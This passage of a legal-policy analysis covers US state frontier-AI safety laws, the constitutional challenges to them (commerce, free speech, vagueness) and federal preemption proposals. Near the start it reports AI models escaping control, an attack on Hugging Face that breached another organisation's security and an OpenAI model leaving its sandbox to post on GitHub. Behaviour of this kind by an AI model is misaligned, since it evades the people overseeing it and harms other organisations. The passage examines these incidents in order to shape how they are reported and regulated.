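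Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, has argued that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible, because SB 1047 would have required precautions before training, but no one can know whether those precautions would have prevented the escape.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring any casualties. It might not cover an escape that doesn't breach another organisation's security, such as a separate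 one in July, when an OpenAI model got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of model theft and loss of control even if no harm follows. They would also let agencies adjust the reporting rules and investigate serious events. Because the reports are so short, a broader duty should add little work for developers. The agency would bear more of the burden, since it would need enough expertise to tell serious warnings from routine failures.

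California's legislative session was nearly over when OpenAI made its request, and SB 53's definition appears to be unchanged. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brought forward some deadlines under the two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The order also convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that the state's November recommendations include continuing oversight of developers and safety and security standards, which would go beyond SB 53.

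### Preparations in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have no compliance record yet. By 1 January 2027, New York's new office must be ready to receive developers' registrations and incident reports, and Illinois must set up its own registration.

Both states use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a second attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same doubts there. New York's office may be able to reduce those doubts through its rulemaking power, for instance by giving examples of "materially increased" risk. Arnold and Llerena also note that some state laws restrict the sharing of assessments of internal use. An important warning could then stay inside an Illinois agency when federal officials are better placed to act on it.

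### Workability and cost

After eleven months, it is clear that large companies can produce the documents SB 53 requires. Anthropic had its framework ready before the law began, and OpenAI released a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies are wealthy and were already publishing such material, so their experience is weak evidence of how well a developer starting from nothing, or a smaller one in the lighter tier, could comply.

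There is much less evidence on cost. No developer appears to have published what it spends to comply with SB 53, and that spending would be hard to separate from the cost of safety work the company would have done anyway. Evidence from California will not include the costs of New York's registration or Illinois' audits.

No one has publicly tested whether 15 days is long enough to report an incident. If the state has received no reports, that could mean no incident qualified or companies failed to report one. The state's first anonymised summary, due in 2027, may not show which. Publishing the number of internal-use summaries as well would help answer Bauer-Kahan's question about compliance without revealing any company's secrets.

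## What courts have said: trade between states, free speech and vagueness

No lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 appears to have become public by the start of December 2026, so the evidence on whether courts would uphold them comes from constitutional doctrine and cases about other laws. The lack of a suit is only weak evidence that the laws are valid. Two of them have yet to take effect, and the main developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so they may see little to gain from a challenge. A court could also rule on whether the laws are constitutional without such a suit, because a developer facing a penalty can raise the issue in its defence.

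Most of the recent rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which block a law while a case continues. To decide whether to grant one, a judge estimates who is likely to win and weighs the harm of waiting. The judge may still rule differently at the end of the case.

### Trade between states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate trade. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct such trade even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding sows in very small pens. The state imports nearly all its pork, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere.

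The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states, and the Supreme Court rejected that as a general rule. They did not claim that California was favouring its own farmers. A challenger can still argue that a law discriminates against out-of-state business or directly regulates dealings with no connection to the state. A challenger can also invoke the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court strikes down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

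The pork producers also lost on the balancing test, by five votes to four, but the five justices gave different reasons. Some thought judges cannot weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral concerns, while others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. The balancing test survives, but courts have little guidance on how to apply it.

A frontier law that covers any developer whose model is available in the state would probably survive all three arguments. None of the enacted laws favours local companies. SB 53 burdens Californian companies most, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California. New York and Illinois mostly regulate developers from elsewhere, but the Supreme Court held in *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) that this alone does not make a law discriminatory.

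Offering a model to a state's residents also creates a clear connection to the state, just as selling pork there does. The case is harder when a model never enters the state. Suppose Larkspur, the invented start-up, trains a frontier model in Texas and uses it only in its Texas offices. New York's law would not apply, because it covers only models with a link to New York. SB 53's definitions contain no such limit. If California demanded an incident report, Larkspur could argue that the state was regulating conduct with no connection to California. A court might avoid the problem by reading such a limit into the act, but stating it in the text would have been safer.

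Courts can weigh a law's burden on trade between states against its benefits. The burden here is mostly writing documents, and no developer has published figures showing that this is expensive. The benefit would be very large if the documents helped prevent mass casualties.

Critics reply that AI models differ from pork. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, told a House subcommittee that developers cannot afford 50 separate training runs, so any state that changes how they train a model changes the model for the whole country. He argued that the pork law, by contrast, did not force producers to change their entire production process or the nature of the product. This is a serious objection to a state law that dictates training, and it would have had some force against SB 1047, which required precautions before training began. The three enacted laws don't prescribe any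 training method, and a developer can train one model and describe it in each state's required format. Frazier testified eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53, and he accepted that states could impose disclosure duties "in particular contexts".

He also argued that only the federal government may regulate frontier AI because the technology affects national security. Existing doctrine doesn't establish that. States have always passed health and safety laws with national effects, and Congress can displace those laws if it objects.

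Industry groups' complaint about conflicting rules is more practical. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned of a "costly compliance landscape", according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Extra cost counts as a burden in the balancing test, but a company would have a much better case if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's. The three frontier laws don't appear to create such a conflict.

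Litigation over California's climate-disclosure laws also suggests that interstate trade is the weaker ground for a challenge. Those laws cover companies across the country that do business in California, and business groups challenged them partly on this ground. Early in the case, the trial court dismissed the claim about regulation beyond California's borders, according to Mondaq. Only a free-speech claim remained, according to Jones Day (2025).

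### How courts review compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The protection is weaker for commercial speech, which traditionally means speech that proposes a sale. Some courts also include other statements closely tied to a company's business dealings. A court chooses among three levels of review, and that choice often determines the outcome of the case.

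| Level of review | Speech it applies to | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose, and no undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going much further than necessary |
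| Strict scrutiny | Noncommercial speech, such as opinions on public questions | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |

The most lenient review comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to include that fact.

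The Court limited the *Zauderer* rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that the rule did not apply because the notice described the state's services, not the clinics' own, and abortion was a controversial subject. It added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

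The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In a passage quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the court accepted that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech. But it treated the platform's opinions about those policies, and its reasons for them, as a different kind of speech and applied strict scrutiny. California's description of the law as a transparency measure did not change this, because the court looked at what the company had to disclose.

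States have had more success when they require disclosure of facts about products. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a Ninth Circuit panel held that Oregon could treat the drug-price information it requires as commercial speech. The panel left open whether the lenient *Zauderer* standard or intermediate scrutiny applied.

### The climate-disclosure ruling

The closest parallel to the frontier laws is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided 2–1 on 9 November 2026. The case concerns two California laws from 2023. SB 253, written by Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks and their plans for reducing them. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies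 and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

The court ruled differently on different kinds of information. It allowed California to require companies to report their own emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy they buy (Scope 2). WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that these figures "function like product warnings in capital markets". The court classed them as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where governments made companies report them.

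The court found that requiring companies to report Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and other third parties, was likely unconstitutional. It held that this information was too remote from a company's operations to count as commercial speech. Companies would also have to rely on other firms' data or on estimates, so the figures might be inaccurate.

SB 261 failed completely. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court regarded these predictions and judgments as value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject. The law failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

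Judge Mark Bennett's partial dissent would have done more damage to disclosure laws. He would have blocked all of SB 253, reasoning that emissions data do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The parties had until 23 November, barring an extension, to ask for a rehearing, and the Supreme Court could also review the case. The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction, and the trial court still has to decide the merits.

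### Incident reports, frameworks and risk assessments

The climate ruling suggests that courts could uphold some duties in a frontier law and strike down others. Incident reports are the safest because they mostly contain facts about a company's own past operations. Of the four items SB 53 requires, only the explanation of why the event qualifies calls for judgment, and usually not much. If a stolen model has caused a death, the company can explain why the event qualifies without taking a position on AI policy. An incident involving deception is harder because the company has to decide whether the event showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".

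The state's case is harder to make because these incident reports are confidential. Emissions figures counted as commercial speech partly because investors could use them, but neither investors nor customers see these reports. The state would have to argue that it needs the information to respond to dangers. Regulators routinely collect accident reports from employers and airlines for that purpose, and a court that struck down the reporting duty would put many such rules in doubt.

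The requirement to publish a safety framework is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. *X Corp.* helps the state because a company's existing policies may be commercial speech. A description of how a developer tests models or protects their weights concerns its own product, and the duty to follow the framework regulates conduct. But a developer that materially changes its framework must also publish a justification, which is a statement of reasons, and the court in *X Corp.* applied strict scrutiny to that kind of speech. The state could answer that explaining a new security procedure is very different from explaining a policy on hate speech, though that answer becomes less persuasive as AI safety becomes more partisan.

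Opponents' best constitutional argument is against the requirement to publish risk assessments. The state makes a company publish its own judgment of how its product might contribute to mass death, using categories the state has chosen. Experts and politicians disagree about these dangers, and the company may think them far-fetched. The assessments contain predictions, like the reports under SB 261. Like Scope 3 figures, they also depend on other people's conduct, since a model helps build a weapon only if somebody tries to build one. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why voluntary reports or state testing would not be enough. It would also need evidence that publishing assessments reduces the danger, and hardly any has emerged in the eleven months since SB 53 took effect.

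The best reply is that a catastrophic-risk assessment describes a product that the company makes and sells. If emissions figures resemble product warnings, a test result showing that a model helps novices make a pathogen resembles them much more closely. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible can say so, because the state does not dictate the assessment's conclusion. Preventing mass casualties is also a more pressing interest than informing investors. The legislature did consider voluntary disclosure and found it uneven.

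This reply is convincing for test results but weaker for forecasts. If Northfield, the invented software firm, reports that its model completed 30% of the steps in a laboratory test, it is stating a fact about its product. An estimate of the chance that terrorists will use the model successfully is a prediction about other people's behavior. A court that followed the climate ruling might uphold a duty to publish the test results but block a duty to publish the forecast.

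Requiring a company to write a risk assessment can raise a First Amendment problem even if the assessment goes only to a state agency. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material, even though the assessments would have been confidential. Confidentiality alone would not be enough to uphold California's requirement that developers send the state summaries of internal-use risks, but that requirement is on firmer ground because those risks concern what a developer's own model might do on its own premises.

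These Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has applied *Zauderer* to health and safety disclosures as well as to misleading advertising, which helps RAISE. It did so in upholding New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, struck down a state law in 2006 that required an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, holding that the sticker conveyed an opinion rather than a fact. A developer could use that decision to challenge the risk summaries in SB 315.

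### Vagueness

A law can also violate the constitutional right to due process if people cannot tell what it requires, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. Courts tolerate more uncertainty in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws, but they tolerate less when a rule affects speech. In 2026 a federal court struck down a California law on recyclability labels on both vagueness and free-speech grounds (*dct strikes down California’s new recyclability law on vagueness/1A grounds*, 2026).

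The definition of a deceptive incident is probably the part of the frontier laws most open to a vagueness challenge, as the disagreement over the Hugging Face attack showed. A developer facing a $1 million penalty over such an incident could argue with some justification that it had no fair warning. A court could protect that developer without striking down the clause, because other incidents, such as an escape that kills someone, clearly qualify.

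Framework requirements are less open to a vagueness challenge, since a developer would struggle to argue that wording it wrote itself is too vague. The first version of RAISE was more open to this challenge because it banned models with an "unreasonable risk."

### What the AI cases add

The AI case that bears most directly on frontier laws concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, claiming that the law compelled its speech, discriminated against its viewpoint, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. The trial court applied intermediate scrutiny and refused a preliminary injunction, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

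The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of the challenge and cited the rulings on drug prices and climate, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

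A victory for California would help the factual parts of SB 53, such as the list of a model's supported languages and intended uses. It would do less for risk assessments, because AB 2013 requires developers to disclose where their data came from, not what might go wrong. A victory for xAI could hurt frontier laws more than a victory for California would help them. As Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the company wants courts to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Few duties in a frontier law fit either category, and the same argument could weaken financial, environmental and safety disclosure requirements.

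Transformer quotes two opponents of the suit who think xAI will probably lose. Both represent advocacy groups, but the judges' questions also suggest that outcome.

The trade-secret claim against AB 2013 carries over less well to SB 53. AB 2013 covers models released as far back as January 2022, before the law existed, so a developer could argue that it expected to keep the information secret. SB 53 applies to new releases and lets developers redact trade secrets. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve", though they also limit what the public learns. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries under AB 2013, which weakens the claim that compliance necessarily gives away secrets.

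In April 2026 xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The act required developers of systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending to disclose and reduce certain risks. xAI argued that it would have to change its Grok model to match the state's views on diversity and discrimination (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It has had a task force on state AI laws since 9 January (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

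Colorado then replaced the act with a narrower law on consequential automated decisions before any court had ruled on the constitutional claims. The case therefore set no precedent for frontier laws, which, unlike the original act, don't tell developers how to treat questions of diversity. It is also unclear how much the lawsuit contributed to the rewrite. Governor Jared Polis had already expressed reservations about the act when he signed it in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

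A Minnesota case is more useful for what it shows about timing. Minnesota's HF 1606 bans AI tools that "nudify" pictures by adding realistic intimate body parts, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricted speech because of its content. *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department filed a statement on 18 August that criticised the law's reach but took no side on the injunction.

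The court refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. Its main reason was that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue. It also found no irreparable harm, and it did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

The free-speech question in Minnesota has little to do with frontier laws, because HF 1606 restricts what tools may produce and requires no disclosures. But the court's reasoning about delay could apply to any state law. Developers have had more than a year to challenge SB 53 and nearly a year to challenge RAISE. If a developer sought an emergency order just before RAISE takes effect, New York could cite the Minnesota ruling, though only as persuasive authority. The developer could still pursue an ordinary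 lawsuit while the law applied.

### Drafting to survive a challenge

A legislature can lower these risks most directly by requiring developers to publish facts, such as the tests they ran, the scores and the safeguards in place at release, and not forecasts of catastrophe. This would lose some useful analysis, but readers could draw their own conclusions from the results. Requiring developers to set measurable thresholds in their frameworks would help in court as well as in enforcement, because a number is easier to defend as a factual statement than a paragraph about how the company thinks about risk. If the state chose the thresholds, it would be regulating the product as well as speech, and the dispute would shift towards the law's effect on interstate trade.

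Narrow definitions make a court less likely to find a law vague, and they show that the law goes no further than it needs to. For example, a reporting duty triggered by a model's unauthorised access to another company's systems, roughly as OpenAI has proposed, would be clearer than one triggered by "materially increased" risk. To address objections about trade between states, a drafter could copy New York's requirement that a model have some connection to the state.

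Confidential reporting protects trade secrets and spares a company from making public statements it disagrees with, but the state can then no longer argue that customers or investors need the report. A bill could require companies to publish basic facts and send sensitive details to the agency, as the enacted laws partly do, and give a separate reason for each duty.

Those reasons need evidence. According to Morrison Foerster, the court in the climate case found that the record did not support California's stated interest in preventing misleading claims by companies. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* instead lists that interest among those the court accepted. A bill's findings are a useful place to collect evidence, although a judge need not accept them. Legislators writing in 2025 had to rely largely on forecasts,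 but later legislators can cite the escapes of 2026 and the limits on what outsiders could learn about them.

A severability clause provides that the rest of a law should stand if a court strikes down part of it. SB 253 has one, but the Ninth Circuit still left the trial court to decide whether Scope 3 could be separated from the rest of the law. If it cannot be, California could lose the emissions reporting that the Ninth Circuit had just allowed. These clauses work best when each duty can operate alone. Incident reporting in the frontier laws probably could, but the duty to follow a framework and the Illinois audit both depend on the framework clause. A drafter could put the duty to have and follow a framework in one section and the duty to publish it in another. If a court then blocked the publication duty, developers would still have to follow their frameworks, and auditors could still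 check whether they did.

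## Federal preemption: what Congress and the White House could undo

Congress could still override a state frontier-AI law that survives every constitutional challenge, because valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law under the Constitution. By the start of December 2026, Congress had not preempted any part of the three frontier laws, but members of both parties had drafted bills that would do so.

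### How federal law displaces state law

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute declares that states may not regulate a subject. Under conflict preemption, a state rule gives way even without such a declaration if a company cannot obey both the rule and federal law, or if the rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Under field preemption, courts conclude that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room, as the Supreme Court has held for the registration of foreign nationals.

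Federal preemption depends on law that Congress has made or has authorised an agency to make. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal officials. It can direct government lawyers to challenge state laws in court, but it doesn't change what those laws require of developers. An agency's policy statement explains how the agency reads existing law, and judges are free to disagree. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), for instance, the Supreme Court declined to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its approval of drug labels blocked lawsuits under state law.

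Conflict and field preemption are little threat to the frontier laws for now, because no federal statute regulates frontier developers.

### Federal measures since July 2025

Most of the dates in the table come from two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*.

| Date | Measure | Effect on state laws | Legal force |
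|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | None; the Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99 to 1 | None |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits against states; loss of some broadband money | Binds federal officials only |
| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Call for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None; a request to Congress |
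| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Three-year bar on state laws about developing models | None; a discussion draft |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement | Claim that some state AI laws conflict with federal law | None yet; would not bind courts |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bar on "new substantive obligations" in three areas | None; a bill in committee |
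| 19 November 2026 | Rep. Lori Trahan's outline of a revised bill | Stricter state laws would stand | None; an outline without bill text |

Supporters of preemption also tried and failed to add it to the fiscal 2026 defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The executive order is the only one of these measures in force. It set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Each suit still needs a legal ground, such as the Constitution or an existing statute, because the order doesn't supply one.

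Under the order's condition on broadband money, a state can lose funds even if no court finds its law invalid. The money comes from BEAD, a federal programme for extending internet access, and the condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. A president can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress allows, so a state could contest this one. The order did not stop the main state laws. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after it, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following summer. The order's effect on bills that never reached a governor is harder to judge, though the White House also wrote to Utah lawmakers opposing a bill there.

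The Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its statement, under which a law like Colorado's original AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The commission's theory would also fit the frontier laws poorly, because it is hard to see how a duty to publish a truthful safety document conflicts with the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices that the commission enforces.

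The most serious attempts have come from Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document in which Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's training-data law, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft itself made no such distinction, so in practice it would have displaced both kinds of law.

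Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, but Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

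The sponsors then spent seven weeks narrowing the clause, according to a press release on Capitol Releases, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge moved from criticism to support. The clause in the FRONTIER Act as introduced covers fewer subjects, but it has no expiry date, so it would bind states until Congress changed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, criticised the June draft's three-year limit, telling a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

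### The Illinois duties under Section 9(b)

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The bill does not define "new". If it means adopted after the federal act, all of SB 315 could survive, but Illinois could not add to it. If it means going beyond the federal duties, Illinois could keep whatever provisions match those duties.

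The sponsors intended a broader result. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at statutes like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The word "enforce" also suggests that the clause covers existing laws. But a court could give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "new" than to a sponsor's summary and decide otherwise. Until it ruled, companies would not know which law they had to follow.

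The next table assumes the sponsors' reading prevails. Its last column also assumes the revised bill keeps H.R. 9925's federal duties and changes only the preemption clause.

| Duty in SB 315 | Closest duty in H.R. 9925 | Under Section 9(b) | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Same, with minimum contents set by regulation | Displaced | Disputable |
| Follow the framework | Same | Arguably survives | Unclear, since the duties match |
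| Publish model reports with risk summaries | Same, and smaller frontier developers must also publish their assessments | Mostly displaced | Probably gives way |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Same, but to the Commerce Department | Displaced | Unclear |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Only knowing misstatements in model reports | Probably displaced | Survives |
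| Have a yearly audit | Similar audit; the largest developers also need an assessment of their safeguards | Displaced | Disputable |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Same deadline, broader definition of an incident | Displaced | Probably gives way |
| Register every year | Same, with a higher daily penalty | Probably displaced | Probably gives way |
| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | None | Survives | Survives |

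The duty to follow a framework might survive Section 9(b), because the clause covers "disclosure" of the framework, not the duty to have or follow one. Only federal law would then require Northfield, the invented software firm, to publish its framework, but Illinois could still penalise the company for breaking it. The ban on misleading statements is more likely to be preempted, since it governs what developers disclose. If it were, Illinois could still use its ordinary consumer-fraud law, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers.

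Whistleblower protection falls outside all three areas, but companies could still dispute one part of it. SB 315 requires large developers to send monthly updates to an employee who reports a danger. Section 9 covers disclosure of safety practices to any "other person", and a company might claim that this includes employees.

Illinois would keep some of its enforcement role. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and to sue under the federal act for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. If Northfield filed an incident report ten days late, it could face a penalty of up to $10 million under the federal act, compared with up to $1 million under SB 315 if a court counted the delay as a single first violation. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop.

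The federal bill's incident rule also improves on the state laws. It counts "loss of control" of a frontier model and theft of its weights as critical safety incidents even if no one is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face, which California decided was not reportable, would very likely have qualified.

The timing is drafted worse. Section 9 has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the act became law. The federal duties to publish model reports and to tell the police about incidents that put lives at imminent risk would begin then too. But developers would not need to have frameworks or audits for another year, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for other incident reports. In the meantime, Illinois could not require developers to publish frameworks, have audits or report those other incidents, and federal law would not yet require it either. One sentence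 tying each part of the preemption to the start of the matching federal duty would fix this.

The preemption also covers more companies than the federal duties do. Only developers of models above 10^26 operations have duties, while Section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a state decided that a small distilled model could help people make pathogens, it could not require the developer to disclose test results, and the federal act would not require disclosure either. The Commerce Department could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them.

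Oddly, the clause does not cover some stricter state measures. It would not preempt an emergency power to shut down a model, like the one in Newsom's November recommendations, because that power is not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. The bill gives the Commerce Secretary a similar power, so a developer could argue that a state shutdown order would obstruct the federal scheme. That would be a conflict preemption argument, and its result would be less predictable than under an express clause.

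### Deciding which law is more protective

Trahan's November outline would replace this ceiling with "floor preemption". The federal act would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. That test is simple to apply to a single number, such as a deadline, but harder to apply to most of the duties, which differ in several ways at once.

The two laws require audits of different companies. Illinois requires an audit from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The federal bill would require one from those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Suppose that in that period Larkspur, the invented start-up, has $120 million in revenue and spends $1.5 billion on AI, while Northfield has $6 billion in revenue and spends $800 million on AI. The federal bill would require an audit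 only of Larkspur, and Illinois only of Northfield, so neither rule is more protective in every case.

The audits also differ in content. The federal auditor could question staff and examine systems, while SB 315 guarantees access only to "materials". But the federal audit covers only compliance with the framework, while the Illinois audit also covers model reports and misleading statements. A court that compared the laws as a whole could find the federal act stronger and set the Illinois audit aside. A court that compared them clause by clause might keep the wider scope of the Illinois audit, and Northfield's auditor would then have to satisfy both laws.

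People will sometimes disagree about what protects the public. If a state requires developers to publish more detail about dangerous capabilities, outsiders can check a company's claims more easily, but attackers may also find it easier to exploit the model. A short reporting deadline gives officials earlier warning, but the reports contain more errors.

The outcome therefore depends on who decides whether a state law is more protective. If the Commerce Department decided, an administration hostile to state regulation could find that few state laws qualify. Courts would be more independent but slower. Federal health-privacy rules already let "more stringent" state laws stand, and they list what makes a law more stringent, such as giving patients greater access to their own records. A revised FRONTIER Act could include a similar list or name the state provisions it preserves. It should also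 specify whether state duties identical to federal ones survive.

### Arguments for one national rulebook

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue. He assumed that fewer state rules would make businesses adopt AI faster, and that faster adoption would raise productivity and therefore taxable income. CCIA chose the values for both effects itself, and its members would benefit from preemption.

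Even if the estimate is right, it is a poor guide to the frontier laws because it covers state AI legislation in general. CCIA counted 1,134 such bills and 131 enactments in 2025. A hospital that buys a chatbot has no duties under SB 53. The law could slow the hospital down only by making developers raise prices or delay releases, and no developer has published evidence of either.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has a better argument about inconsistent rules. He told the December panel that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He added that states might define AI products differently, and that the cost could drive smaller businesses out of some states. These are real problems for companies that serve consumers, but they are less pressing in frontier safety, where the three enacted laws share a compute threshold,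 a revenue threshold and most of their wording. That could change, since Michigan's pending bill relies on spending thresholds and each new state law could introduce different definitions.

The national security argument for preemption has two parts. The first is that a patchwork of fifty state laws could make the country fall behind China, as Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the federal bill, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is hard to reconcile with three laws that mostly require very rich companies to produce documents. The second is that federal agencies are better equipped, because they have classified intelligence and can act on a danger in every state at once. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model provisionally for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days. Sending sensitive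 risk assessments to several state agencies also creates more places from which a foreign government could steal them. These points make a strong case for a federal law but a weaker one for removing state laws, since a report filed in Illinois would not prevent a federal suspension.

### Arguments for state authority

Supporters of state laws point out that no federal law exists. Since the Senate rejected the moratorium, three states have enacted frontier laws and Congress has enacted none. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, wrote after the executive order that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". On this view, a state that stopped legislating because of the order, the framework or the commission's statement would be deferring to documents that cannot displace its laws.

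Many state legislators agree. In June, about 200 of them from most states, including Fiefia and the New York sponsors of RAISE, signed a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They objected that the June draft would override state laws on developing AI "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This was true of several subjects the letter raised, including models trained on copyrighted work, but not of frontier safety, where the draft did contain replacements. The legislators also predicted that companies would use a broad preemption clause to attack laws Congress had never meant to displace.

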